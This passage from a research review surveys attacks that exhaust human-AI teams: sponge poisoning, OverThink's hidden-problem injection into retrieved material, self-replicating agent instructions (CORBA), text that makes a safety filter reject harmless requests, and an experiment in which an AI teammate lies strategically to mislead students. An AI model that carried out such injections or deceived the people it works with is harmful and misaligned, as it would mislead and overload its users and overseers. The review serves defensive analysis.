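The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second activates more neurons. A larger *λ* gives more weight to wasting energy. The attacker needs to control only a few of the training updates, for example as an outside contractor or as one of many participants who train a shared model. Because the model stays accurate, it can pass the customer's acceptance test.

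Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets and two types of network, and found that it could almost cancel the benefit of chips that skip zeros. The size of that benefit depends on the chip. One design they cite raised the number of inputs processed per second by a factor of 1.37, on average, and halved energy use. Losing that whole benefit would reduce the system's speed by about 27%, far less than the worst slowdowns from sponge examples. But the loss would affect every user's cases, and those that normally finish just within a time limit could exceed it.

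They also showed that a defender can repair a poisoned model by reversing the objective, so that training reduces neuron activity, but concluded that this may require more resources than most users have. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) extends the attack to models that run on users' devices, where energy and delay limits are tighter.

More recent work attacks spiking networks, in which neurons communicate through brief pulses and use almost no energy when silent. This makes them attractive for battery-powered cameras and health monitors. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, searched for inputs that cause as many pulses as possible without changing the predicted class. With white-box access and a separate search for each input, they multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6. The prediction stayed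 the same for at least 98% of inputs.

Running such a search for every input would be difficult on a device in constant use. Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore also built a single pattern that an attacker can add to all inputs, for instance through a compromised sensor driver. The pattern took about a minute to compute but raised the number of operations by only 9–24%. They estimated energy use from the operation count and a chip's published figures, rather than measuring it on a device.

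The attacker avoids causing a noticeable delay, since a slow device might arouse suspicion. This kind of attack could drain a health monitor's battery, but it would not make more cases exceed a time limit and pass to a clinician.

### Slowdown attacks on reasoning models

A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, can waste a great deal of computation even without an attacker. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such models produced long, repetitive reasoning about sums as simple as 2 + 3.

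The survey distinguishes overthinking from what it calls unbounded drift. A model that overthinks stays on the task and eventually stops by itself, but writes far more than it needs to. In unbounded drift, the model's output strays from the task or gets stuck in a loop, and may continue until something outside the model stops it.

*OverThink* (2025) describes an attack on applications in which a reasoning model reads material from untrusted sources. The attacker hides an unrelated problem in that material to make the model generate as many reasoning tokens as possible without changing its answer to the user's question. The model works on the problem but still gives the expected answer, so the user has little reason to suspect an attack.

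The number of reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times on a reading-comprehension test, 27 times on questions about current facts and 12 times on multi-step reasoning problems. The researchers used at most 200 samples from each dataset. The differences may partly reflect how much reasoning each task normally needs, since a model that normally writes little has more room for a large proportional increase.

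Token counts measure delay only indirectly. If a model normally reasons about a case for three seconds, 46 times as many tokens would take more than two minutes at the same speed. Whether that delay affects a reviewer depends on the time limit and on how much spare computing power the provider has.

Missing or false information in a question can also make a model overthink. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that overthinking occurs mainly when a question has no answer or contains a false premise. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), which presents a black-box attack on reasoning models, cites a related finding that models tend to reason in circles instead of declining to answer when a question lacks essential information.

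Such questions come closest to an input that would exhaust both the model and the person. A loan application with a crucial document missing may keep the model busy and also be hard for a person to assess. But a model that does not detect that it cannot answer will not escalate the case to the person unless it reaches a time limit. Nobody seems to have tested such inputs on a human-AI team.

Researchers disagree about how far the older attacks apply to current models. *Chatter Attack* (2026) argues that they do not transfer directly to modern language models, which generate text token by token, and describes the original sponge attack as maximising neuron activity. That description fits the image experiments better than the text experiments, in which the search optimised energy or time. Shumailov and colleagues' translation models also already generated text token by token. The results from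 those models may still be a poor guide to current systems, which are much larger and run on different hardware.

### Attacks on agents and robots

AI agents give an attacker more places to create work, because an agent may call tools, start other programs or exchange messages with other agents. *OverThink* reports initial results in which coding agents' use of reasoning tokens rose by up to 12.7 times.

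Zhang, Wang and colleagues' survey covers two attacks designed to target agents. LeechHijack secretly makes an agent do extra computation for the attacker while its output still looks normal, so an organisation that checked only the final answers could miss it. CORBA spreads instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next, so that the agents keep triggering each other.

Agents can also create work for people by failing. *Inducing Overthink* cites a software engineering study in which overthinking agents planned at length instead of acting, took unauthorised actions or gave up too soon. If an agent gives up, its user has to finish the task, even without a formal deferral rule.

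*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines attacks that use text a robot sees through its camera. The researchers found that this text reliably slowed the robot's model only when the text seemed to demand more reasoning. The attacker needs access to the robot's surroundings but not to its software.

### The state of defences against slowdowns

Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring how much time or energy a model uses on normal inputs before deployment, then halting the processing of any input that exceeds a set limit. The user then receives an error message. This protects the servers, but in a human-AI team somebody may have to decide the case that produced the error.

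In *OverThink*'s tests, filters, paraphrasing and software that looks for hidden instructions were largely ineffective. Such defences have little to detect when an attack adds an ordinary-looking problem and preserves the right answer.

Many methods can shorten a model's reasoning, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that most aim to save money on ordinary questions. Few have been tested against an attacker who adapts to them. The researchers are more positive about defences for ordinary language models, which include systems that detect loops or schedule requests that need heavy computation separately. Defences against endless reasoning remain scarce, and researchers have barely explored how to protect agents.

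The attacks are also difficult to compare because some studies count tokens, others measure energy or response time, and there is no standard test. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), an earlier survey, notes that many white-box attacks target one particular model or setting. A large increase in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would affect a commercial system whose structure the attacker does not know.

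### Lowering confidence without changing the answer

A multi-exit image classifier stops processing an input early if its confidence at an intermediate layer is high enough, so low-confidence inputs take more computation. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe an earlier attack by Hong and colleagues that keeps confidence below the threshold at each of these exits, so the image has to pass through every layer. As they describe it, the attack only adds computation, but if confidence in the final answer also stayed below a team's escalation threshold, the image would take up a reviewer's time as well.

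*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes ACE, a method that directly attacks a model's confidence by making tiny changes to an image. If the model has classified the image correctly, ACE moves it closer to the boundary between classes, which lowers the model's confidence. If the model is wrong, ACE moves the image away from the boundary, which makes the model more confident in its mistake. Whenever a change would alter the predicted class, ACE tries a smaller one, so accuracy stays the same.

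The black-box version calculates the changes on a group of other models and queries the target only for its predicted label. In both versions, the attacker needs the correct label, or a good guess at it, to know whether to raise or lower confidence. A DDoD attacker would not need the label, because they want confidence to fall whether or not the answer is right.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by calculating the error rate among the predictions a model would keep at each possible confidence threshold, then averaging these rates. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, this average rose from 7% to 44% in a black-box attack that changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range. The model's overall accuracy stayed at 76%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

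The white-box results were worse. Almost all of the 20% of predictions that another classifier, EfficientNet, was most confident about were wrong. The model misclassifies only about 22% of images overall, so the attack had moved most of its errors into that top 20%.

#### A queue full of the wrong cases

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a system that learns when to abstain from giving an answer. In a human-AI team, a reviewer would decide the cases on which it abstains. One version of SelectiveNet answers 77.8% of images in a standard test set. The published error rates imply the following results for 1,000 images:

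| | Without an attack | Under a white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images the AI settles | 778 | 778 |
| AI mistakes among them | 5 | 64 |
| Images left for a reviewer | 222 | 222 |
| AI mistakes among them | 59 | 0 |

The attack doesn't change the reviewer's workload, but it changes which images the reviewer sees. Without an attack, the AI would have got about a quarter of those images wrong. Under attack, the AI's preferred answer is right for practically all of them, and nearly all its mistakes go through without review, so even a perfect reviewer with plenty of time could not improve the team's decisions.

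The comparison fixes the share of images on which the model abstains, so the number left for the reviewer stays constant. With a fixed confidence threshold, as in the mail filter, that number would rise. Galil and El-Yaniv did not count how many cases would cross such a threshold, and that count is needed to estimate the effect of a DDoD attack.

Combining several models offers some protection. A black-box attack designed on similar models raised the average error rate from 6% to 28% for a group of five ResNet50 models, compared with 7% to 44% for a single one. Standard adversarial training, which trains a model on manipulated images, did not provide significant protection.

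### Sending cases to the wrong person

Some systems must choose among several experts. In a method called learning to defer, a component called the rejector scores the AI and each expert, and the case goes to whichever scores highest. A hospital could use this to send unusual scans to the right specialist.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked the rejector instead of the AI's predictions. They studied systems in which the AI model and the experts are already fixed and only the rejector still has to learn. Their untargeted attack makes a small change to the input so that the case goes to someone other than the best decision-maker. Their targeted attack sends it to an expert of the attacker's choice. It searches among all inputs within a small distance of the original for the one that minimises:

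weight × loss for assigning the case to the chosen expert

The loss is low when the rejector strongly prefers that expert. The weight reflects how badly the other decision-makers would do on the original input, so it stays constant during the search. The attacker therefore needs to know how the rejector scores cases, but not which answer is correct.

Montreuil and colleagues suggest a financial motive, in which a specialist who earns a fee for each case could work with the attacker to receive more referrals. The same method could exhaust one person while the rest of the team had time to spare. In the earlier example of five reviewers, each can decide 24 cases a day and receives an average of 20. If the system assigned cases to named reviewers instead of a shared queue, redirecting five cases to one of them would take that person above capacity, even though total escalations would remain at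 100, below the team's limit of 120.

Montreuil and colleagues report that the attacks work against existing systems and that their training method, SARD, makes the rejector much more robust. SARD trains the rejector against the worst small change an attacker could make to each input. They mention overwhelming the experts as a danger, but their framework has no queue, so the cost of consulting an expert depends on the case and the expert's answer but not on how many other cases that expert already has.

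### Making safety filters reject harmless requests

Many AI services use a separate model to block dangerous requests. Most attacks on these filters are meant to get harmful content past them, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for text that would make a filter reject any request containing it. They favoured text that was short and did not look obviously dangerous.

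Researchers with white-box access to Llama Guard 3, a publicly available filter model, used about 30 characters of text to make it block more than 97% of harmless requests, including programming questions, mathematics and reading-comprehension tasks. They designed the text on one set of requests and tested it on another, so the result does not depend on a particular question.

The researchers also tampered with the training of ChatGPT models. With no more than 20 poisoned examples, they made a model refuse 78% of harmless requests. This attack required the ability to retrain the model, which an ordinary user of someone else's service would not have. A variation plants a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase.

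An obstacle to the short-text attack is that the attacker must insert the text into other people's requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest exploiting a software flaw, tricking users into adopting a corrupted template, or taking over part of an agent system. The same text appears in every affected request, so the service may be able to remove it once somebody notices it.

Many services refuse a blocked request without escalating it to an employee. If staff review every block, however, the number of cases can rise quickly. Suppose the team in the earlier example uses such a filter and 200 of its 2,000 daily inputs contain the inserted text. At a rejection rate of 97%, reviewers would receive 194 harmless cases from this source alone, but they can decide only 120 cases a day.

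### How much human work would follow?

These experiments measure tokens, energy, confidence or refusals. None of them measures how long reviewers spent on the attacker's inputs or how many other cases they missed as a result. Estimating either from these results requires assumptions about the deferral rule, the time limit and the staff.

The figures for computation and for confidence also come from different inputs. Only the result for the Azure translator, whose confidence stayed high while it ran slowly, gives direct evidence of how the two effects combine. An experiment could record computation, confidence and whether the system escalated the input, for each crafted input, to show how often one input can exhaust both the machine and the person.

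Inputs that confuse the AI may be easy for people to review. An image altered by less than half a percent probably looks ordinary to a clinician, who could read it as quickly as any other. The attack would then fill the queue without making each review harder. An ambiguous email or an incomplete loan application might occupy a reviewer for much longer, even if a computer could generate it without any special technique. Counting the inputs that fool the AI is therefore a poor way to measure the attack's burden on the team unless researchers also time the reviewers.

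## Controlled experiments on people working with automated systems

The models of overload rely on assumptions about how people respond to false alarms, rare threats and time pressure. Researchers have studied each of these conditions in experiments with volunteers, and some have tested people working with an AI that gives bad advice. Most of these experiments were not designed to study exhaustion attacks, but their measurements can replace some of the models' assumptions.

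### A queue full of false alarms

An intrusion detection system watches a computer network and raises an alarm when activity looks suspicious. An analyst then decides whether to investigate the alarm further. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how analysts' work changes when more of the alarms are false.

Fifty-two people recruited at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mostly novices, played a junior analyst. Each simulated alarm reported "impossible travel", meaning that the same account had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. This can be a sign of a stolen password, but it can also be harmless, for instance when the user connects through a service that routes traffic via another country.

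Participants saw the number of successful and failed logins from each city, the type of internet provider and a few other details. A handbook listed typical travel times and explained common causes of false alarms. Participants chose whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst. They had no time limit, and nobody told them how reliable the system was or whether their decisions were right.

Layman and Roden had one group judge 25 true and 25 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 50%, and the other judge 7 true and 43 false alarms, a rate of 86%. They excluded one participant who failed an attention check, which left 25 people in the first group and 26 in the second.

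| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (mean) | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Precision (median) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Time per alarm (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| Share of all alarms judged correctly (mean) | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in hit rate was not.

#### How much of the lost precision is arithmetic?

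The fall in precision reflects a different mix of true and false alarms rather than a serious loss of skill. Both groups judged about three quarters of their alarms correctly. The first group caught 78% of the true alarms, so it must have dismissed about 72% of the false ones to judge 75% of all alarms correctly. The middle column below shows what those two rates would produce with the second group's alarms.

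| | 50% group | 50% group's rates, 86% group's alarms | 86% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 19.5 of 25 | 5.5 of 7 | 4.8 of 7 |
| False alarms escalated | 7 of 25 | 12 of 43 | 9.8 of 43 |
| Precision | 74% | 31% | 33% |

These figures come from group averages, so they differ slightly from the published medians. If the second group had behaved exactly like the first, its precision would have been 31%, slightly lower than it actually was. Layman and Roden suggest that the first group became better at recognising harmless alarms because it saw more real threats, but it had no such advantage on these averages.

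Lower precision still creates work for the senior analyst, who in this scenario would have to open about 1.4 escalated cases to find one real threat in the first group, and three in the second.

#### Slower reviews

The extra time per alarm matters more for an exhaustion attack. At 21.4 seconds instead of 15.6, a person gets through 27% fewer alarms in an hour. If the five reviewers in the earlier queue example slowed by the same proportion, their capacity would fall from 120 cases a day to about 87. They could then no longer handle their usual 100 cases, even if the attacker added none.

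Layman and Roden think people who saw few true alarms may have struggled to learn what one looks like. A simpler possibility is that false alarms take longer to judge. If false alarms took about 24 seconds each and true alarms about 8, the mix of alarms alone would produce both groups' averages, without anyone changing how they worked. Layman and Roden say someone still needs to compare the times for true and false alarms. An attacker gains in either case, but better training would help more if the problem is learning.

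#### What happened to the hit rate

The second group had only seven true alarms, so each one changed a person's hit rate by 14 percentage points. Individual scores also varied widely. A rough calculation from the published spread suggests that the higher false alarm rate could plausibly have had any effect from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 21. The results therefore don't show that people maintain their hit rates when false alarms are frequent.

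The participants do not seem to have been worn out. Both groups gave similar ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration, and the slowest person finished the main task in 31 minutes. Layman and Roden varied the mix of alarms but not their number, and they let everyone finish. A DDoD attack would change both the mix and the number, and reviewers would have to work for much longer.

#### Alarms that are hard for people

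*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), an earlier paper on the test software, reports that on average about 75% of participants judged an alarm correctly, but for the hardest alarm only 29% of the first group and 16% of the second did. Several of the confusing alarms had harmless causes, including trips between European cities that were only just possible and phones that contacted their home network while the owner was abroad.

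Ordinary users often set off such alarms, so an attacker who imitated them would not need any technique for confusing an AI. The software also records when a person opens and decides each alarm, so researchers could use it to measure how much of a reviewer's time a crafted input takes up.

### When threats become rare

Harmless cases also make real threats a smaller share of what reviewers see. People are more likely to miss rare targets, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

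Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, used a simulated office job to test whether email attacks succeed more often when they are rarer. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, so halving the attack rate from 20% to 10% would reduce accuracy by roughly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%.

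The sample was small: 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), an article by a security company. If the three groups were equal in size, the result for the 1% attack rate depends on about 33 attack emails. Only three attack rates were tested, so the exact shape of the curve through them is also uncertain.

At Layman and Roden's higher false alarm rate, 14% of alarms were true, well above the level at which Sawyer and Hancock found the clearest effect. This may be why Layman and Roden saw no significant drop in the hit rate. They suggest that analysts may start to miss more attacks only when true alarms are very rare.

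In the mail filter example, 12.5% of the escalated messages were malicious on an ordinary day. To lower that share to 1%, an attacker would have to raise the number of escalated messages to 2,500, more than ten times what the analysts can read in a day. Most of the malicious messages would then go unread, and the prevalence effect would add little to the damage.

An attacker can also make threats rare without flooding the team, by sending fewer of them. Sawyer and Hancock consider the possibility of deliberately putting an opponent's staff in this state. They also describe a "prevalence paradox" that arises without such a plan. As automatic filters stop more attacks, staff see fewer and become more likely to miss the ones that get through.

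Long shifts may add to the problem, since vigilance declines over time, but Layman and Roden's participants probably finished too soon to show much decline. They made faster decisions as the session went on, perhaps because they had learned the task or were getting tired.

### Learning from the wrong mix

A long period of mostly harmless cases could also affect how well people recognise threats later. In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, Dutt, Ahn and colleagues trained two groups on cases with different proportions of threats, then gave both the same test.

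Participants saw 25 network events in each round, with a new one every four seconds, and marked the ones they thought were threats. An event counted as a threat if it came from outside the company and had triggered an alert, but participants had to work out this rule themselves. In ten training rounds, one group (20 people) saw 3 threats per round and the other (18 people) saw 13. After each training round, participants learned how many events they had judged correctly but not which ones. Both groups then had a test round with 8 threats.

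In the test round, the group trained on frequent threats caught 81% of the threats, while the group trained on rare threats caught 37%. Both groups took the same test, so the mix of events can't explain this gap. The group trained on rare threats marked 4% of harmless events as threats, compared with 8% for the group trained on frequent threats, but that difference was not significant.

The participants' notes on their strategies offer an explanation. Those who had seen few threats paid more attention to whether an event's description contained the word "malicious", which was an unreliable clue. The five clues they mentioned most often did not include alerts, which were part of the actual rule.

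Payment may also have contributed. Participants gained one cent for each event they judged correctly in training and lost one cent for each mistake. Someone who marked nothing earned 19 of a possible 25 cents when 3 of the 25 events were threats, but lost a cent when 13 were. People who saw only 3 threats therefore had much less reason to look for the rule.

The effect would probably be smaller for experienced analysts, who already know what a threat looks like. The result is more worrying for new staff, who could learn the wrong clues if they trained on a queue an attacker had filled with harmless cases. Each round lasted less than two minutes, so the experiment cannot show how long such habits would last in a real job.

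### Deciding against the clock

Reviewers in a human-AI team often see the AI's suggestion before they decide, and they may accept it without checking if they have too little time. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), using puzzles in which participants chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms.

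The AI recommended the best medicine (1 point) 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one (0.5 points) 20% of the time, and a wrong one (0 points) the remaining 20%. A person who always followed the AI would average 0.70 points.

In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Half of the groups worked under time pressure, with one timer for the whole session and another for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed without penalty. Some participants had no AI, some saw an AI's recommendation with the puzzle, and some saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

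| | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
| AI's advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |

Participants who saw the advice first worked almost twice as fast under time pressure and lost only three points of accuracy. But when the AI recommended a wrong or second-best medicine, they followed it 59% of the time with timers, compared with 41% without. Among participants who answered before seeing the advice, the figure rose only from 36% to 44%.

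Accuracy stayed high because the AI was usually right, so following it more often added correct answers as well as wrong ones. This might not hold during an attack. In the experiment, 40 of every 100 recommendations were wrong or second-best, and people would have accepted about 16 of these without timers and 24 with them. If an attack raised the number of bad recommendations to 80 and people accepted the same shares, they would accept about 33 without timers and 47 with them. Time pressure would then cause about 14 more bad decisions per 100 cases, compared with about 7 at the experiment's error rate.

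#### Advice that comes only sometimes

Another group received a random mix of puzzles with the advice shown first, shown after an initial answer, or not shown at all. Without time pressure, these people accepted bad advice shown first more often than people who always saw the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues call this the scarcity effect. They did not find it under time pressure, when people already relied heavily on the advice.

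The finding may be relevant to sponge inputs, which could slow an AI so much that reviewers get its advice on only some cases. Reviewers might then trust the remaining advice more. However, participants in the experiment had no reason to think the AI was failing, and a visibly faulty system might make reviewers trust the advice less.

#### Habits that outlast the timer

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave 159 people four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Time pressure did not significantly increase their acceptance of bad advice, probably because people kept up their faster pace after the timers disappeared, which made the two kinds of block similar. Reviewers might also keep hurrying after a flood has ended, but a 20-minute session provides little evidence about whether this would last until the next day.

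People also differed in how much they relied on the AI, and those who accepted a lot of bad advice early on usually continued to do so. Swaroop and colleagues looked separately at the half of participants who relied on it most. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first, although answering first takes time that an overloaded team lacks.

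#### Other findings on time pressure

Time pressure does not always increase reliance on AI. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, described by Swaroop and colleagues, people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then reconsider. Shortening the time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the time to reconsider usually reduced it, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

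The participants in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments were not experts, and they could solve every puzzle from the information on the screen. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested 28 trained pathology experts on a routine task, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in an image. The experts judged 20 images alone, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They had a timer for half of the images each time.

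The experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. They also followed it more closely when its estimate matched their earlier mistake, a form of confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen this bias, but it appeared to weaken it. Hurried experts may have paid less attention to whether the AI agreed with them, which would reduce errors from confirmation bias but also weaken their independent check on the AI.

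### Wrong advice and manipulated scans

Experts can also accept bad advice even without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which experts labelling dividing cells failed to reject many of the false labels that researchers deliberately introduced. In another study they cite, physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors.

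Bad advice may also take up time. Swaroop and colleagues describe research on clinical annotation in which people took longer and were less accurate when the AI's recommendation was wrong than when it was right. This fits Tag and colleagues' clinic scenario, in which the attack makes each case take longer.

#### Testing the AI and the radiologists

An attacker could also manipulate the image that both the AI and the clinician see. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used image-generating neural networks to add signs of cancer to healthy mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and remove them from mammograms of patients with cancer.

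The diagnostic AI classified 363 of the original test images correctly but misclassified the manipulated versions of 251 of these, or 69%. Removing signs of cancer caused errors more often than adding them. The AI missed 42 of 44 cancers whose signs had been removed and wrongly reported cancer in 209 of 319 healthy patients.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at a mix of real and manipulated images. They identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. They had to say whether each image was real, not whether the patient had cancer, so the study does not show how many wrong diagnoses would have followed. Zhou and colleagues assume that a radiologist who recognised a fake would not trust any diagnosis based on it.

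The paper also points out that an image with invisible changes may be easier for a radiologist to handle. The AI gives a wrong answer, but the radiologist still sees the original signs of disease or health and may notice the contradiction. This supports the earlier suggestion that inputs that confuse an AI are not always hard for people to judge.

#### The cost of suspicion

Zhou and colleagues' results on real images are more relevant to exhaustion than their results on fakes. In one session, the radiologists judged 100 images without being told that all of them were real. Two radiologists recognised about 90% of the images as real. Another recognised only 60%, and either called the rest fake or was unsure about them.

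That person's score on real images rose to 94% in the next session, when half of the images were fake and so offered a comparison. The researchers then trained the radiologists by showing them 100 real images beside their manipulated versions. Afterwards, two of the five were significantly worse at recognising real images, and the other three did not change significantly.

A hospital that warned its staff about manipulated scans could therefore create extra work. If radiologists doubted one in ten of 200 genuine scans a day, someone would have to check 20 of them unnecessarily. An attacker might cause this with a few obvious fakes or a credible threat. The rate of doubt in a hospital would probably be lower than in the study, because Zhou and colleagues used reduced-resolution images, and hospital radiologists can consult a patient's history and earlier scans.

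A more direct test would have the AI and clinicians diagnose the same altered images. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* describes this comparison with blur instead of an attack. Ten radiologists read the same 720 breast examinations, each with a different degree of blur, and decided whether each breast showed cancer. The same design could measure the effects of an exhaustion attack if researchers also recorded how long each reading took and how often the AI would have escalated cases.

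### An AI teammate that lies

The most direct experimental attack on a human-AI team relies on deception rather than exhaustion. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) asked 25 teams of three university students to answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. The students did not know that the assistant would begin to mislead them.

In each round, the students first answered alone. They then saw one another's answers and the AI's, discussed them, and divided points among the four team members according to whose answer they trusted. The team's score was the number of points it placed on correct answers. The students learned the right answer at the end of each round, so they could see who was reliable.

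In the first ten rounds, the AI answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. In the other 15, it chose when to lie. Its lies were hard to spot because it supported the student with the best record whenever that student was wrong. When all three students were right, the AI also gave the correct answer, which helped preserve their trust.

The AI timed its attacks by predicting how the team would redistribute its trust. For twelve teams, it used a psychological model in which trust depends on the AI's past successes and failures. For thirteen others, it used a neural network trained on how people had behaved in the game. Average scores fell under both attacks, but the fall was statistically significant only with the neural network (*p* < 0.01, versus *p* = 0.12 with the psychological model). The neural network attack also did significantly more damage than the other.

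Every team faced the attack after the honest rounds, and no group played all 25 rounds with an honest AI, so tiredness or harder questions could explain some of the fall in scores. They are less likely to explain the difference between the two versions, since both sets of teams followed the same schedule.

The attack shows how trust changes when an AI misbehaves, although it did not add cases or reduce the time for each decision. The students gave fewer points to the AI's answers as its mistakes accumulated, especially with the neural network. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent the harm. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, an attacker also lost influence once people stopped listening to the AI.

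A team that no longer trusts its AI has to decide more cases alone, and handing them to another AI may not solve the problem. Musaffar and colleagues gave several language models the records of the games and asked them to divide the points. The models' scores also fell during the attack, and the two reasoning models lost the most.

### Slower without a deadline, more reliant with one

Layman and Roden's participants slowed down when most of the alarms were false, while Swaroop and colleagues' participants sped up when they saw a timer. The deadline probably explains much of the difference. Reviewers with no time limit will fall behind when they receive a flood of alerts. If a manager presses them to clear the queue, they will work faster, and those who see the AI's advice are likely to accept more of its mistakes.

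The puzzle experiment also gives a first measurement of how much accuracy people lose when they work faster, which the models of overload left open. Under time pressure, participants without AI worked almost twice as fast, and their accuracy fell by 23% of its original value. The team at 150% utilisation in the earlier example would not need to speed up that much, and reviewing everything faster was better than letting the excess lapse only if its hit rate stayed above 60%. If the reviewers' 90% hit rate fell by the same proportion as the participants' accuracy, it would be about 70%, and they would catch seven of the ten real threats instead of the six they would catch by letting the excess lapse.

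That slightly favours hurrying. But accuracy on puzzles is a rough substitute for the hit rate on rare threats, and the participants hurried for 20 minutes, not a whole shift. A small further loss from fatigue would cancel the gain.

Reviewers' reliance on the AI during an attack is harder to predict, because a DDoD attack could produce both time pressure, which made people in the experiments rely on AI more, and visible mistakes, which made them trust it less. The students in the trivia game learned the correct answer after every round, but Layman and Roden gave their participants no feedback, and they say real security work doesn't provide it either. When reviewers don't see the AI's mistakes, they have less reason to stop trusting it, so time pressure may have the stronger influence.

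None of these experiments slowed an AI and overloaded its reviewers at the same time, and adding up the separate effects could misestimate the combined effect. For example, reviewers who save time by accepting the AI's answers cannot do so when the AI is too slow to give any. They would be closer to the participants without AI in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, whose accuracy fell by 15 points under time pressure, compared with three points for participants with AI.

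## Field data from hospitals

Hospital records show, often over months or years, what clinicians do when they receive more alerts, messages or patients than they can handle. These overloads were mostly accidental, so nobody chose the cases to confuse an AI. The studies also measure different harms. Many record delays or ignored alerts, but few establish whether clinicians missed something important or patients were harmed.

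### Reminders that clinicians stop accepting

Medical record software often shows a reminder when a clinician opens a patient's file, for instance that a vaccination is due. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The data covered about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Fixed rules rather than a trained AI triggered the reminders, but the clinician's task was similar to reviewing an AI's output. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

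Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for such low rates. One was overload, in which people get too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

The results partly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

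A 30% drop is large enough that adding reminders can reduce the number clinicians act on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers acceptance to 14%, the clinician acts on only 0.56. However, the study compared different clinicians and did not test the effect of adding reminders. Sicker patients trigger more reminders and leave less time for each one, and adjusting for the number of illnesses corrects for this only roughly.

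The number of visits a clinician handled per year made no significant difference. This is consistent with the queue models, because annual visits are a poor measure of how busy someone is at a given moment. A part-time doctor can have few visits a year and still be overloaded every working day.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. In an earlier study they cite, however, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

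The override rates for repeated alerts are the most relevant to an attacker. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first one. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. An attacker could try to make dismissal a habit by repeating a feint until reviewers dismissed its alert automatically, then launching a real attack that triggered the same alert. But clinicians who have already considered a warning about a patient often have good reason to dismiss it again, so these rates do not prove that they had stopped reading the alerts.

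### Overrides that are not mistakes

Ancker and colleagues did not check which overrides were correct, and a high override rate can reflect good judgement. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts matter. A clinician who accepts exactly those 10 has an override rate of 90% and makes no mistakes. Another who accepts 20 at random has a lower override rate, 80%, but misses about 8 of the 10 that matter.

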